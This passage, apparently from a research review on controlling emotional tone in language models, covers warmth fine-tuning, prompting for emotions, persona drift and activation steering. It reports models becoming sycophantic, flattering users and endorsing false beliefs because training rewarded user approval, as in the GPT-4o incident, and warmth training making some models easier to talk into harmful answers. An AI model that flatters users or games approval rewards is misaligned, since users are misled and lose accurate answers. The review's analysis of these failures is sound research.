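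OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it individually.

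OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a choice it later called wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests to the release process and said it would treat personality problems as reasons to block a release.

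The episode is weaker evidence about warmth than the Oxford experiment, because OpenAI published no error rates and the update changed several things besides tone, including the use of memory and newer data. The cause OpenAI suspects is closer to RLVER's reward, which was a simulated user's mood, than to friendly rewriting. In both cases training favoured replies that pleased the user, and the reward did not depend on whether the user had good reason to be pleased.

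### Warmth or fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues supplied the control that the *Nature* study lacked. They rebuilt its dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one used the Oxford team's warm style throughout, and one matched the tone to the subject. They trained three small models of 7 to 8 billion weights on each. The table gives the percentage points that each model lost on three of the question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues had used:

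| Model | TriviaQA, original replies | TriviaQA, warm replies | TruthfulQA, original replies | TruthfulQA, warm replies | MedQA, original replies | MedQA, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 |

Averaged over the table, training on the original replies lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, and training on warm ones lowered it by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the drop comes from the mismatch between training on long conversations and testing on single questions.

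That conclusion is well supported for small models but doesn't transfer easily to the *Nature* study. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, which gave the models more opportunity to forget, and their models were of the size that Ibrahim and colleagues had found most fragile. In the *Nature* study's larger models, cold training on the same conversations did little or no harm, which is hard to explain if the conversations were the cause. Shi and colleagues also scored TriviaQA by exact match and TruthfulQA by multiple choice, so a model could score lower just because it had become chattier. And they didn't test their original-reply models on sad users with false beliefs, the condition that produced the largest losses at Oxford.

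Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth does reduce honesty and accuracy. One of their tests, also drawn from the MASK benchmark, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states without pressure. They compared uniformly warm training with training that varied tone by subject, using three models and two datasets. The uniformly warm model was less honest in all six comparisons, by between 3 and 29 points. They also tried the Oxford team's description of warmth as a system prompt, which cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. This involved no training, so forgetting can't explain the drop. The same prompt raised Llama 8B's score in school mathematics from 39% to 65%, probably because a long, detailed prompt led it to reason more.

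*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models of up to 20 billion weights. Agreeable personas made models such as Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B clearly more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on some others.

### Warm replies to difficult people

If the content of the warm text matters, better examples should reduce the harm. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this for safety instead of accuracy. They began with ShareGPT conversations and the Oxford team's warm rewriting, then made a second dataset in which GPT-4o rewrote both sides of the conversation. It made the user's messages blunt, sceptical and hard to please, and the replies warm and calming. These conversations show warmth towards people who push back, not only towards people being comforted.

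They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Training on ordinary warm rewrites made two of them easier to talk into harmful answers. The paired version made all four harder to talk into such answers, and they still scored as warmer than the originals. Changing only the user's side of the training conversations made the models safer, but they lost the extra warmth. The training replies therefore had to include friendly refusals for a model to learn both warmth and safety.

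Cheung and Yang did not repeat the tests with false beliefs, and MMLU scores fell modestly in every model, so their result doesn't show that the same data would protect accuracy. They also chose the disagreeable personality by trying ten personality types on one of the models and one of the safety tests they used later, so the other three models are better evidence that the method works.

Readers don't seem to need flattery to perceive warmth. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They found the critical replies the least warm, but past a certain point more validation did not make replies seem warmer. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where the most sycophantic replies did seem warmer.

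Training a model to sound warm does not have to make it less accurate, but the warmth training that Ibrahim and colleagues used probably did. Their instructions called for replies to be rewritten in the manner of a supportive friend who validates feelings, whatever the subject. This is the kind of rigidity that Dong and colleagues criticized, because the tone stays the same even when the situation calls for a plain correction. A more decisive experiment would train large models on the same conversations with either the original replies, warm replies, or warm replies that openly disagree with the user, and then test all three versions with sad users who hold false beliefs.

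### Attempts to keep both

Shi and colleagues tried to vary the tone by subject, using a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. The answers were direct for mathematics and law, firm for users who seek agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on this set did much less harm. Llama 8B's score in school mathematics rose by 2 points, whereas it had fallen by 14 after training on the original ShareGPT replies. But training on the same set with uniformly warm answers also did little harm to mathematics, so the choice of examples probably helped more there than the choice of tone. Varying the tone helped most with honesty and sycophancy, but Llama 8B still resisted the user's view in fewer than one in ten of the sycophancy questions.

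Anthropic reports a larger improvement in a deployed model. After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance conversations, and the improvement carried over to other subjects.

Reducing sycophancy can also go too far. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored sycophancy separately from whether a model acknowledged the user's feelings. A simulated user talked with each of eight current models for five exchanges, repeating requests and pushing back. In one scenario, a user worried about a performance review pressed the model to justify manipulated test data. Under an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test like the one at Oxford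 would miss most of them.

A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64.4% to 7.4%. It also made the model ignore or misrepresent users' feelings in 41.8% of the conversations that tested for this, up from 5.5%. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while the rate at which it ignored or misrepresented feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

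Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked the model to be firm about facts and proportionately warm, and tried it on four of the models. Sycophancy fell by about half or more in each, to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and the number of conversations that failed to acknowledge feelings stayed at two or fewer out of 110. The researchers tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The accuracy prompt still produced the least sycophancy, by 5 to 18 percentage points.

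## Asking for an emotion in the prompt

Pulipaka and colleagues used prompts to change how the models treated users' feelings, without changing the models' weights. Prompting requires no graphics cards or emotional conversations for training. Anyone who can describe a tone can ask for it, and ChatGPT users can also choose one from a menu.

### Why a request works

The system prompt is part of the text from which a model predicts each token. In human writing, a description of a mood usually comes with words that fit it. For example, a novel that introduces a furious landlord gives the landlord furious lines. A model that has learned this pattern makes furious words more probable after a description of fury. Instruction tuning strengthens the effect because it trains the model on many examples where the answer follows the instruction.

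An instruction such as "Always reply in anger" affects the output through a mechanism called attention. When a layer computes the activations for a new token, it mixes in the activations of earlier tokens, including those of the instruction. The formula behind the Emotional Chatting Machine therefore still applies, with the text of the prompt in place of the emotion label e. The model interprets the word "anger" using whatever it learned about anger from its whole training text, whereas the Emotional Chatting Machine learned what its label Angry meant only from Weibo replies.

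The simplest prompt names the emotion. A developer can also give coordinates, such as a valence of −0.5 and an arousal of 0.866 for tense displeasure. If a tone is hard to name, the prompt can include a few sample messages with replies in that tone, and the model continues the pattern. Zheng and colleagues used examples this way to have ChatGPT write emotional support dialogues.

A persona prompt describes a character, and the model infers how that character would sound. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models stick to assigned roles, includes a lich-king called Lord Malachar, whose manner is "cold, eloquent, and dripping with disdain". This describes contempt, which isn't one of Ekman's six emotions, so an emotion embedding limited to those six has no setting for it.

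### Twelve emotional states in numbers

In *AI with Emotions*, Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025) tested whether models can express an emotion specified by numbers. They told nine models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, to play a character whose emotional state was given as values between −1 and 1 for arousal and valence, the two dimensions of Russell's circumplex model. The 12 states were spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle. In each state, the models answered ten open questions, such as "What does freedom mean to you?", for a total of 120 replies per model.

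A separate classifier, trained on Reddit comments, gave each reply one of 28 labels. Ishikawa and Yoshino placed every label except "neutral" on the same circle and scored each reply by the cosine of the angle between the requested state and the label. A request for valence −0.5 and arousal 0.866, for example, corresponds to 120 degrees. A reply labelled "nervousness", at about 93 degrees, scores 0.89, and one labelled "caring", roughly opposite the request, scores −0.88.

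They then repeated the test with 12 emotion words, such as "tense" and "serene", in place of the numbers, and told the models not to use the word itself. The average scores were:

| Model | State given as numbers | State given as a word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.147 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4 | 0.542 | 0.434 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.395 |
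| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.439 | 0.270 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.319 | 0.589 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.528 | 0.555 |
| Command R+ | 0.456 | 0.586 |

All nine models averaged above Ishikawa and Yoshino's baseline of 0.061, so all of them responded to the request. A perfect score was not achievable, because the classifier averaged only 0.680 on comments that people had written and labelled. GPT-4's 0.542 is therefore closer to the practical limit than a comparison with a perfect score suggests.

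Control was still imprecise, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an error of 60 degrees, or two steps around the circle. That is accurate enough to separate distress from contentment, but not "afraid" from "frustrated", which lie only 24 degrees apart. Ishikawa and Yoshino argue that people also confuse neighbouring emotions in what others say, which is a fair point, but they did not test people for comparison.

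The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test used only ten questions. The classifier is also biased towards some regions of the circle, because few of its labels describe sleepy or calm states. Ishikawa and Yoshino suspect that people in such moods rarely post on Reddit.

### Characters from saints to villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can play people who are nothing like a helpful assistant. The scenes come from an existing collection based on fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, are virtuous, and flawed-but-good characters mean well but behave imperfectly. Egoists put their own interests first, and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*, set out to do harm. The test has 800 characters, 200 at each level.

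The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and the scene, and leaves the model to write what follows. A model judge then looks for moments that are out of character and gives each a severity from 1 to 5. The score is:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, D_m is the highest severity, and T is the number of turns the character speaks, which adjusts for longer scenes having more room for mistakes. A character with lapses of severity 3 and 1 in four turns scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

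The average score across all models was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed-but-good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes when characters become selfish, and malice adds little. The result barely changed when the prompt addressed the model as the character instead of as an actor playing one. Letting models reason before they wrote did not help. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, played villains best at 2.96, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did worst at 2.33.

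Yi and colleagues also averaged the penalties for each character trait. Among villains, the highest were for "Hypocritical" (3.55), "Deceitful" (3.54) and "Selfish" (3.52). They conclude that safety training suppresses behaviour that conflicts with honesty and helpfulness. Their figures for some common traits complicate that conclusion (a higher penalty is worse, and a dash means that no character at that level had the trait):

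| Trait | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | – | 3.06 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Cruel | – | – | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Selfish | – | 3.26 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Kind | 3.17 | 3.31 | – | – |
| Loyal | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.74 |

"Loyal" has a higher penalty than "Manipulative" at every level where both occur, and no safety rule discourages loyalty. Each character has several traits, so a penalty attributed to one trait may be caused by another.

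The models were much worse at writing concealed menace than open rage. In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of the paranoid king Erawan. GLM-4.6 wrote a contest of hints and provocations, and the judge took off 8 points. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve hurled insults and Erawan made physical threats, and the judge took off 16. Across all the models, Francis Begbie, the hot-tempered brawler of *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of 1.29, compared with 3.88 for John Beecham, the withdrawn killer in *The Alienist*.

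### Whether safety training flattens emotion

The villain test is weak support for the common view that safety training gives chatbots their even, pleasant tone, because Yi and colleagues did not compare any model before and after such training. They point to the low scores of the Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored even lower. Villains also made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection. If they are as rare in fiction generally, models may have had less practice writing them.

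*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) compared models before and after alignment. It found that alignment after the first stage of fine-tuning considerably widens the gap between moral and immoral characters, because it makes the words an immoral character needs less probable. The gap narrowed when the researchers boosted the suppressed traits as the model chose its tokens, with no further training, so the model could still write such characters but had become less likely to do so.

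*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. The base models matched people's behaviour better in almost every pairing. The average effect was small (d = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models), but it grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. The comparison covered human behaviour in general, not emotion in particular.

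The evidence on emotion itself is mixed. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured how much frustration models expressed when they continued a text. The base versions of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the open model OLMo expressed broadly similar amounts. Further training reduced frustration in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. From a neutral start, the finished Gemma model expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the other two finished models. Flattening therefore depends on how a developer trains the model and isn't an inevitable result of turning a text predictor into an assistant.

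*Whether, Not Which* (2026) looked at activations and found that a model's emotion signals exist before alignment, and that alignment reorganizes them and makes them easier to use. Ishikawa and Yoshino's results are consistent with this, since all nine of their models had been through assistant training and still expressed displeasure on request. GPT-3.5 turbo, which seemed the flattest, improved from 0.147 to 0.524 when the prompt used a word instead of numbers.

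Safety training probably makes default replies calmer, and it makes convincing deceit and selfishness harder to get from a prompt. But it does not flatten emotional expression in general, since models that portrayed schemers poorly still wrote plenty of rage.

Yi and colleagues tested models from 2025 that developers have since replaced, so the scores don't show how current models would do. Villain scores were already rising between releases of GLM, from 2.55 in version 4.5 to 2.96 in version 4.6, and of DeepSeek, from 2.41 in V3 to 2.71 in V3.1. GLM-4.6 still scored about 0.3 lower on villains than on the other three levels. The widening gap between base and finished Qwen models suggests that not every developer's newer models will improve.

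### Tone settings in ChatGPT

OpenAI added a menu of personalities to ChatGPT in 2025 and revised it that November, when it released GPT-5.1. The revision renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky to a list that also had Cynical and Nerdy (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.1*, 2025). The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a single default can't suit everyone.

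OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* shows how each style answers the same question. When a user wonders whether an hour's silence after a message means something, Efficient answers "You are assuming intent from silence", while Cynical says "people ghost their own laundry longer than that". The personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. Code, emails and résumés are supposed to follow the request rather than the personality, so a user who has chosen Friendly should still get plain Python.

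OpenAI added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji to ChatGPT on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Each can be set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how the warmth setting changes the reply to a request for interview tips. The sample reply begins "You've got this. A little prep goes a long way" with More, and "Preparation should include company research, practiced responses to common questions" with Less.

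OpenAI promises that the cooler setting will keep replies as long and as complete as before. In this pair, the warmer sample is less complete, since it leaves out company research and the advice to confirm the logistics. One example proves little, but it shows that content can change along with tone.

OpenAI publishes little about how the settings work. The help page for the characteristics only explains that ChatGPT will try to follow the chosen style. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent’s personality* describes putting a personality into the system prompt and compares this to ChatGPT's presets, which suggests that the presets are at least partly prompts.

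OpenAI confirmed this for one preset when it investigated why its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 80 times as often as other replies. The personality's published system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and didn't mention goblins.

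A prompt alone would not have caused the problem. OpenAI had also trained the model to follow the Nerdy style, using reinforcement learning that rewarded replies in that style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other replies to the same task. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's replies went into later training data, which reinforced the pattern.

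OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. The Nerdy prompt brought out a manner that the model had already been trained to produce. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the other presets, or the settings for warmth and enthusiasm, have their own rewards.

### Wording, degree and fit

Whether a model follows a request for an emotion can depend on the phrasing, and the best phrasing varies by model. GPT-3.5 turbo followed emotion words far better than numerical coordinates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with numbers (0.439 against 0.270). Part of the difference may come from the test design, because only the numbers were evenly spaced around the circle. All the models could explain Russell's circumplex model when asked, but that was not enough to make them follow its coordinates. Phrasing mattered little in the villain test,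 where addressing the model as the character or as an actor changed the averages by at most 0.06.

The strength of an emotion is harder to control with a prompt than the kind of emotion. Ishikawa and Yoshino kept every state at full strength, so they have no evidence about mild emotions. A prompt can include "slightly annoyed", but "slightly" has no fixed size, so two models may express different amounts of annoyance. In Kim's tests with numerical targets of varying strength, a system prompt was less precise than training. ChatGPT avoids this problem by offering only three warmth settings, but it doesn't specify how much warmer More is than Default.

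A fixed instruction also still applies when the situation changes. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, a system prompt for warmth reduced accuracy somewhat, though less consistently than training for warmth did. The personality a user selects in ChatGPT applies to all their chats, including existing ones, so a person who chose Cynical for fun may get the same sarcasm on a bad day. According to OpenAI, though, Cynical is meant to give direct answers when it matters, and a user's requests during a conversation can modify the style.

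Unlike an emotion embedding, a prompt can include exceptions to the tone it asks for, though only for situations its writer foresaw. In *RoleFUZZER*, the character Lord Malachar must stay menacing and reject all offers of friendship, but if the user says the safeword "lantern", the model should calm or pause the scene.

### Drift over long conversations

A persona prompt is strongest at the start of a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas*, measured drift in newer models and over much longer conversations. They write each reply as:

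r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

Here p is the persona prompt, h is the conversation so far, and u is the user's latest message. The length of p stays fixed while h grows. Their longest conversation with Gemma 3 27B reached about 75,000 tokens, so a 100-token persona prompt would make up one token in 750.

Researchers gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, while others consisted of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. At ten points along the way, the researchers tested the model's personality, style, obedience and safety.

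The models lost their characters in both kinds of conversation, and lost them faster when the user asked for practical help. They went back to sounding like assistants with no persona rather than becoming erratic. The researchers identified word patterns that distinguished each character from the plain model, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston of *Beauty and the Beast*. By the last round, the number of these patterns had fallen by 41%.

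The return to default manners also changed what the models would do. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, Gemma at first gave atmospheric advice on staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused, even for fiction. Larger models lost less of the persona, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones tested. None of the conversations came near the models' context limits, so the early text was still available to them.

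These conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection of real ones, and GPT-4o or a list of stock queries supplied the user's side, so an ordinary chat should lose less of its persona. The researchers suggest that the accumulating text dilutes the persona's influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports a similar hypothesis about attention and a 2026 finding that models from several families follow instructions less as conversations get longer.

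Drift can also start early and lead away from the assistant's normal manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several fields, with three models, and tracked how far the models' activations moved from those of their default character. The activations moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI is self-aware. Developers who want a steady, comforting tone need it most in conversations about emotional problems.

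### What prompting has in its favour

Prompting is much less rigid than earlier methods. The Emotional Chatting Machine would have needed new labels and retraining to express fear. With a prompt, a user can ask for fear, contempt or the tired kindness of a night nurse, change the request in the next message, and specify when the model should use a particular tone.

Prompting requires no new dataset, but the results still depend on the developer's training data. The developer may not describe that data and, as the goblin example shows, can overlook what it has taught a model. Users cannot correct such a habit by changing the data.

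Newer models have tended to be easier to control by prompt. GPT-4 followed Ishikawa and Yoshino's coordinates far better than GPT-3.5 turbo did. In an example OpenAI gave when it introduced GPT-5.1, a user asked for replies of exactly six words, and GPT-5.1 kept to the rule while GPT-5 broke it at the next question. But GPT-4o, which came after GPT-4, scored lower on the same coordinates (0.420 against 0.542), so a developer who moves a prompt to a newer model has to test the tone again.

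## Emotion vectors added inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, whereas a prompt changes them only through the text it adds. A developer records how the activations change when the model writes emotionally, stores that change as a vector, and adds the vector to the activations while the model writes something else. The model returns to its usual tone as soon as the developer stops adding the vector.

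### How to extract an emotion vector

Dong and colleagues follow four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 500 questions.
2. The model that will be steered answers a question twice, once neutrally and once in the chosen emotion.
3. A program records the activations at every layer and averages them over the tokens of each answer, so an answer leaves one list of numbers per layer.
4. At each layer, the program subtracts the neutral list from the emotional one and averages the differences over all the questions for that emotion.

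For an emotion e, a layer l and N questions q, this gives:

v(e, l) = (1/N) × Σ [ h_l(q, e) − h_l(q, neutral) ]

While the model writes a new reply, the program adds the result to the activations for each token:

h_l becomes h_l + α × v(e, l)

Because both answers address the same question, subtracting their activations cancels most of the information about that question. Averaging the differences over many pairs shrinks whatever is specific to one pair. The change that recurs across pairs remains, including any habit that comes with the emotion, such as exclamation marks or shorter sentences.

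A real model has thousands of activations per token at each layer. With three activations, two questions and invented figures, the calculation for sadness looks like this:

| | Neutral answer | Sad answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) | (1.4, 0.9, −0.5) | (0.4, 0.7, 0.0) |
| Question 2 | (0.2, −0.3, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.9, −0.2) |

The average difference is v = (0.3, 0.8, −0.1). Suppose the model's activations are (2.0, 1.0, −2.0) while it answers a new question. At a strength of 1 they become (2.3, 1.8, −2.1), and at a strength of 2 they become (2.6, 2.6, −2.2).

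Papers measure steering strength in different units. In Dong and colleagues' method, a strength of 1 adds the whole average difference between emotional and neutral answers. In the example, the vector has a length of 0.86 and the activations have a length of 3, so the vector is 29% as long as the activations it changes. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), the added vector is only 1%, 2.5% or 5% as long as the activations. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) also scales its vectors to the typical size of a model's activations, and caps the strength. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* notes that the same strength has a much larger effect when the vector is added at many layers.

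### What the emotion costs

In the first version of Dong and colleagues' paper, from February 2025, Llama 3.1 scored as follows (topic adherence is the share of replies that touched on the question at all):

| Steering strength | Emotion probability | Topic adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

When the emotion vector is added at double strength, every Llama 3.1 reply is emotional, and two thirds are unrelated to the question. The other models stayed on topic better at single strength, so Llama 3.1 is an unfavourable case, but a developer can't know in advance whether their model will behave the same way.

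One of Dong and colleagues' examples is a question about when a shop closes. A reply that expresses delight or dread but never mentions opening hours counts as a success on emotion and a failure on topic. Because the topic test is so lenient, 0.61 probably overstates the share of replies that would have been useful.

The arithmetic suggests why this happens. The sadness vector is an average over many questions, so it holds almost no information about the shop, and the stronger it is, the more it outweighs the information about the shop in the activations. The activations from the example, (2.0, 1.0, −2.0), and those of a very different question, (−1.0, 2.0, 2.0), have a cosine similarity of −0.44. After the program adds the sadness vector to both at double strength, the similarity is 0.25. The rest of the network then has more difficulty telling the two questions apart, and the model is more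 likely to answer both with the same sad remarks.

The emotion scores may overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. Of the 400 test questions, 250 came from the set that Dong and colleagues had used to extract the vectors, so only the other 150 tested the vectors on new material. The main results also use a "base vector", the average of the vectors for all five emotions. A high score for that vector shows that the replies became emotional, but not that an operator can choose which emotion they express, such as fear instead of anger.

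### EmoVec's attempt to purify the vector

A vector made from a few hundred answers may contain traces of their subject matter. EmoVec, a method from researchers at Renmin University of China and Tencent, is meant to remove those traces. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (August 2026) covers eight emotions, Dong and colleagues' five plus anticipation, surprise and trust.

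A language model expanded short descriptions of social situations into 160 scenarios per emotion, and people filtered them. Half were used to extract vectors and half for testing. In one scenario, a partner has spent much of the couple's emergency fund without asking, and the question is "Facing this situation, how do you feel inside?" The model answered once under a prompt that forbade emotional language and once under a prompt that asked for the emotion "vividly". A judge model scored both answers, and only pairs with good scores were kept.

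The purification then runs as follows, where t is a scenario for emotion e:

1. Shift: Δ(e, t) = h(emotional answer) − h(neutral answer)
2. Mean shift: M(e) = the average of Δ(e, t) over all scenarios for that emotion
3. Centring: Δ′(e, t) = Δ(e, t) − M(e)
4. Removal: pool the centred shifts of all eight emotions, find the k directions along which they vary most, and delete those directions from each shift
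5. Vector: v(e) = the direction along which the remaining shifts for emotion e vary most, with a length of 1

The problem is that EmoVec's third step subtracts and discards M(e), the average difference between emotional and neutral answers. Dong and colleagues use this same difference as their emotion vector.

Suppose there are three angry scenarios and only two activations, the first tracking anger and the second tracking how much the answer is about money. The shifts are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), and their mean is (3, 0), which contains only anger. Centring the shifts by subtracting this mean gives (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so the anger is lost and the direction of greatest variation is money. The removal step can't restore the anger. If money was a common subject, that step would delete the money direction and leave the next-largest difference between scenarios.

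The researchers describe the centred shifts as "noise induced by scenario specific semantics", but then extract the emotion vector from them. The vector's sign is also ambiguous, because a direction of greatest variation can point either way. Here (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally valid, and the formulas include no rule for choosing between them, so a positive strength could push in either direction.

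Some scenarios provoke more anger than others, so angry answers might differ mostly in how angry they are, and a vector along that line would control the intensity of the anger. The researchers don't make this argument, and if intensity varies in a similar way across all eight emotions, the removal step would delete that variation.

One of their own figures also conflicts with the formulas. It plots the purified shifts, and the eight emotions form compact, well-separated clusters. Under the formulas as written, centring puts the middle of every emotion's cluster at zero, and deleting the same directions from all of them keeps it there, so the clusters should lie on top of one another. The likeliest explanation is that the code does something different from the text, such as subtracting one mean for all the emotions together. That would keep the differences between them. (The circuit method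 in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* keeps the emotion by subtracting the average over six emotions within each scenario, but EmoVec gives each scenario only one emotion.)

### Gains of up to 21%

Whatever the code computes, the steered replies did become more emotional. GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 100 for the target emotion, and the averages over the eight emotions were:

| Model | Unsteered | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 50 |
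|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 71.3 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 85.7 |

The smaller Qwen model had the largest average gain, 21%, or 14.7 points. The unsteered models already scored about 70, which the scoring guide describes as strong and vivid expression. Such high scores fit badly with the researchers' premise that safety training leaves models emotionally flat, and they leave little room for improvement. The scores were probably high because a model had written the scenarios to provoke the target emotion.

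Increasing the steering strength affects individual emotions unevenly. Llama's disgust score was 51.3 unsteered, 61.6 at strength 5, 54.2 at strength 10 and 63.1 at strength 50. Trust in the largest model barely changed, from 76.95 unsteered to 76.85 at full strength. The biggest gain was 49%, for sadness in the same model, but GPT-4o agreed least with human raters on sadness (a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.75 on average).

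The researchers compared steered replies from the smaller Qwen model with unsteered ones to measure how much the meaning changed. Similarity fell from 1.00 to 0.92 at strength 5, 0.89 at strength 10 and 0.80 at strength 50. On GPT-4o's consistency scale, the score at full strength was 76.8 out of 100.

The starting value of 1.00 must come from comparing a reply with itself. The models picked their words partly at random, so two unsteered replies to the same question would also differ, and some of the drop to 0.92 may be unrelated to steering. The later drop from 0.92 to 0.80 is better evidence of a downside to steering. It looks milder than what happened to Llama 3.1 under Dong and colleagues' method, but the two measures aren't comparable, and a question about one's feelings is much easier to answer emotionally than a question about a shop.

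### Why the last layer is a special place

EmoVec adds its vector only at the final layer. The researchers chose that layer because a simple classifier could detect emotion most easily there, but the classifier's task was to separate the social media posts of depressed people from those of a control group, not to distinguish emotions such as anger and trust. The layer where an emotion is easiest to detect also may not be the best place to change it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found that valence is strongly present in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B and collapses towards the later ones, while Apertus-8B shows the opposite pattern, so a rule about layers that suits one model may fail for another.

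The choice has a consequence that the researchers don't discuss. The final layer's activations go almost directly into the word scores. Leaving aside a rescaling step, if U_i holds the weights for word i, then:

score(i) = U_i · (h + αv) = U_i · h + α (U_i · v)

The second term is a bonus for word i that doesn't depend on the sentence. Suppose the weights for "grief" are (0.5, 2.0, 0.0). With the sadness vector from the earlier example, the bonus is 1.75 at a strength of 1, which multiplies the odds of "grief" relative to a word with no bonus by about 5.8. At a strength of 2, the factor is 33. Affect-LM used the same form of bonus, β (V_i · g(e)), in 2017. Its weakness, that a word gets the same push whether or not it fits, should therefore carry over, although a modern language model starts from far better probabilities. A vector added at a middle layer still passes through the layers above,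 which can change its effect according to the context.

### Strength that depends on the situation

One strength for every message is a crude setting, so EmoVec also has an adaptive version. A small network with two layers reads the context c and produces a number λ(c), and the program scales the push by that number and by the length of the current activations, written ‖h‖:

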